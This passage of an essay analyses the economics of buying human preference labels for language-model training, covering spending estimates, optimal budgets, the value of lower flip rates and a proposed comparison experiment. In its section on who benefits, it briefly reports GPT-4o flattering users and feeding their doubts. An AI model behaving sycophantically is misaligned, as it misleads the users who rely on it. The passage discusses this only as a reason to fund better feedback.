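Preference labels probably account for only a small part of the $7 billion. DePue writes that demand has moved from unskilled labelling to expert workflows, simulated work environments for AI agents, and difficult evaluations. Lambert has described a similar shift towards writing prompts and tasks. An expert may spend a day on one such task, while comparing two answers takes minutes.

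No vendor publishes a breakdown, but the scale can be roughly estimated. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues used in their example budget, a million judgements would cost $500,000. At $20 each, which would pay for some expert time, they would cost $20 million, or 0.3% of DePue's total. Ten developers each buying a million expert judgements a year at that price would account for less than 3% of the total. The growth of data companies is therefore very weak evidence of whether preference labelling has enough money.

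DePue also argues that additional data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may be worth a great deal if it lets a model do a whole job instead of 99% of it. His evidence is that vendors' revenues have kept rising even as they sell more specialised data. Rising sales suggest that developers see this value and are responding to it, which weakens the case that they are making a lasting mistake. One reader replied that better methods for models to learn on the job could reduce the need for this data. DePue's argument is also more about knowledge and tasks missing from the training data than about how accurately people choose between answers.

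*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a much larger estimate, but for the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch. It covers 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Most of that text comes from books, websites and code whose writers received nothing, and Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should compensate them. Doing so would not change the text or the models, so the estimate is relevant to fair pay but not to whether more labels would make models better.

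### If judging is cheap

If judging an answer is easier than writing one, labels are cheaper, which is a reason to buy more of them but also means that a given number takes less money. Some people argue from the ease of judging that we should spend more on labels, but it doesn't show this on its own. The previous section also gave reasons to doubt that judging is easier for difficult tasks.

Suppose that a developer loses a/√n dollars from errors that remain after buying n labels, and that each label costs c dollars. The square root reflects the way random error shrinks as data accumulates. The developer wants to minimise:

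total cost = a/√n + c × n

The minimum is at n = (a/2c)^(2/3). Let a be $2 million, so that at $1 a label the developer should buy 10,000 labels.

| Price of a label | Labels to buy | Spending on labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 15,900 | $7,900 |
| $1.00 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2.00 | 6,300 | $12,600 |

If the price per label halves, the best response is to buy 59% more labels and spend 21% less. These figures assume that the remaining loss is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of labels. If it is inversely proportional to n^k instead, the best budget is proportional to c^(k/(1+k)), where c is the price per label, so the budget shrinks as labels get cheaper for any positive k.

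An important exception is when a kind of judgement is so expensive that a developer buys none. Making it cheaper can then lead the developer to start buying it. The researcher who couldn't afford software engineers to judge code might have started buying their judgements if a tool had cut the time the engineers needed by 90%. On the other hand, a developer can replace many routine human labels with much cheaper AI feedback.

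On this reasoning, the harder answers are to judge, the stronger the case for a large labelling budget. A developer that needs tax lawyers to compare answers has to pay more for each label, and should usually spend more in total even though it will buy fewer labels.

None of this shows whether developers should spend more or less on labelling than they do now. How easy the judgments are affects the price of a label, but whether labelling is under-funded depends on what the next label is worth. If a developer has so many labels that another thousand would change nothing, it is not under-investing, even if those labels were cheap.

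### How much an accurate label is worth

A developer can also spend extra money on better labels instead of more of them. For random flips on close pairs, the value of a label is proportional to (1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate, so the most a developer should pay for a more accurate label is:

price multiple = ((1 − 2 × new flip rate) / (1 − 2 × old flip rate))²

If better training cuts the flip rate from 25% to 15%, the multiple is (0.7/0.5)² = 1.96. To establish a true 55% preference by the standard used earlier, a developer would need 1,600 labels at a 25% flip rate and 816 at 15%. If ordinary labels cost $1 each, the better ones are cheaper overall at any price below $1.96.

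The same improvement of ten percentage points is worth more when the labels are worse to begin with:

| Old flip rate | New flip rate | Most that a label is worth, as a multiple of the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 20% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0% | 1.6 |

By this reasoning, if the team's labels had a flip rate of 25%, the researcher who would have paid three times as much would have been right to do so only if the higher price brought the rate below about 7%. With a starting rate of 40%, anything below about 33% would have been enough. The offer is therefore better evidence of how bad the researcher thought the existing feedback was than of whether the field as a whole spends too little.

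Some ways of improving accuracy cost more than they are worth, such as taking a majority vote of three annotators when new pairs are cheap. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the vote makes a label 1.9 times as valuable but three times as expensive.

Other improvements look like good value. The interface that breaks answers into short claims raised people's accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% and added 18 seconds to each comparison. By the formula, this makes each judgement worth almost twice as much, so the extra time is worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. Errors in the reference labels don't affect this result if they are independent, because they shrink the margin over chance by the same proportion for both accuracy figures. But the study used only ten conversations, and the calculation ignores the cost of running GPT-4 to prepare the claims.

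It makes sense to pay still more for careful labelling when pairs are expensive to prepare. Suppose an expert charges $1 to write the prompt and another $1 to label the pair. Cutting flipped labels from 25% to 15% makes the whole pair worth up to $3.92, which leaves up to $2.92 for the label.

On clear pairs, the value of accuracy depends on what the developer wants to learn. If it only wants to know which answer people prefer, and 90% of them prefer the same one, it needs few labels either way, about 25 if the flip rate is 25% and about 13 if it is 15%. If it wants to know how strong the preference is, each label at the 15% rate is as informative as 2.4 labels at the 25% rate, because random flips make a strong preference look moderate.

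The formula applies only to random errors. When most annotators share a bias, one who checks the facts is worth a far higher multiple than any in the table. Paying more for each label also won't remove "flips" that are sincere differences of opinion.

Some methods may also fail entirely below a minimum annotation quality. One reader of the founders' account argued that annotators must reliably read and follow instructions before researchers can try more complex arrangements, such as having annotators work with a tool that searches for flaws. If so, spending enough to reach that level would bring a benefit that no smooth formula captures.

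### Who gets the benefit

A developer can spend the amount on labelling that maximizes its own profits and still spend too little for society as a whole. When a model flatters its users and feeds their doubts, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, the users suffer much of the harm. The two founders expected better data to give a training signal that "points more accurately at human values", which would also benefit people who never pay the developer.

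The founders also considered the risk that better labels might make a model seem well behaved without solving deeper problems, and that the more useful model could attract still more investment in AI. They thought the benefits were greater, but they had not estimated the benefits or the risks.

Copying by rivals could also discourage spending. A reader of Zhu and Kang's post asked whether data loses its value once other companies train on the outputs of a model built with it. If so, a developer pays the full cost of good labels and shares the benefit with its competitors. DePue expects almost the opposite, that private data will become a major lasting advantage. The answer probably depends on the kind of data. A rival can copy a chatbot's tone from a modest number of its answers, but not the range of expert tasks behind its other abilities.

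However, copying wouldn't show that labels are under-funded relative to model work. Rivals who train on a model's outputs benefit from its developer's computing power and research as well as its labels, so copying reduces the incentive to spend on all three.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The direct test is an experiment in which a developer spends the same extra sum in different ways. Suppose it starts with one model and its current labelling budget, then adds $1 million in four separate versions of the project:

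- more labels from the same annotators
- the same number of labels, with more time, better instructions or more expert annotators
- more computing power for the same training method
- more researchers' time spent on the method itself

The developer would then compare how much each version improved the policy. If either of the first two gave the largest gain, labelling would be under-funded at that budget. If computing gave the largest gain, the low share in Zhipu's accounts might be right. The developer should repeat the test with different sums, because the first extra million may improve the policy much more than the fifth.

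How the developer measures improvement matters as much as the budgets. Evaluating with new labels from the same annotators would reward a model for learning their habits, so the judges need trusted answers where these exist and enough time to check facts where they don't. Measuring the difference between two versions to within about two percentage points takes roughly 5,000 judgements of each version against the starting model. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce models of different quality.

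The cost of labels has to include the time of the researchers who write instructions and answer annotators' questions. On a project like WebGPT, where data took 60% of the team's effort, leaving out that time would make labels look much cheaper than they are. The experiment should also report results separately for qualities such as factual accuracy, style and safety, because a developer may already buy too many judgements of tone and too few from people who can spot a mistake in tax law.

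Without an experiment, three figures from each large developer would help: what it spends on preference labels alone, what it pays per label at different levels of quality, and how often labels at each price match a careful expert's verdict. The price formula could then show whether the developer is passing up improvements that would pay for themselves. Comparing budgets would still be necessary to judge whether the same money would do more good if spent on computing power. As of December 2026, the public figures on spending combine preference labels with every other kind of data, and the published experiments on label quality rarely report what better labels cost.
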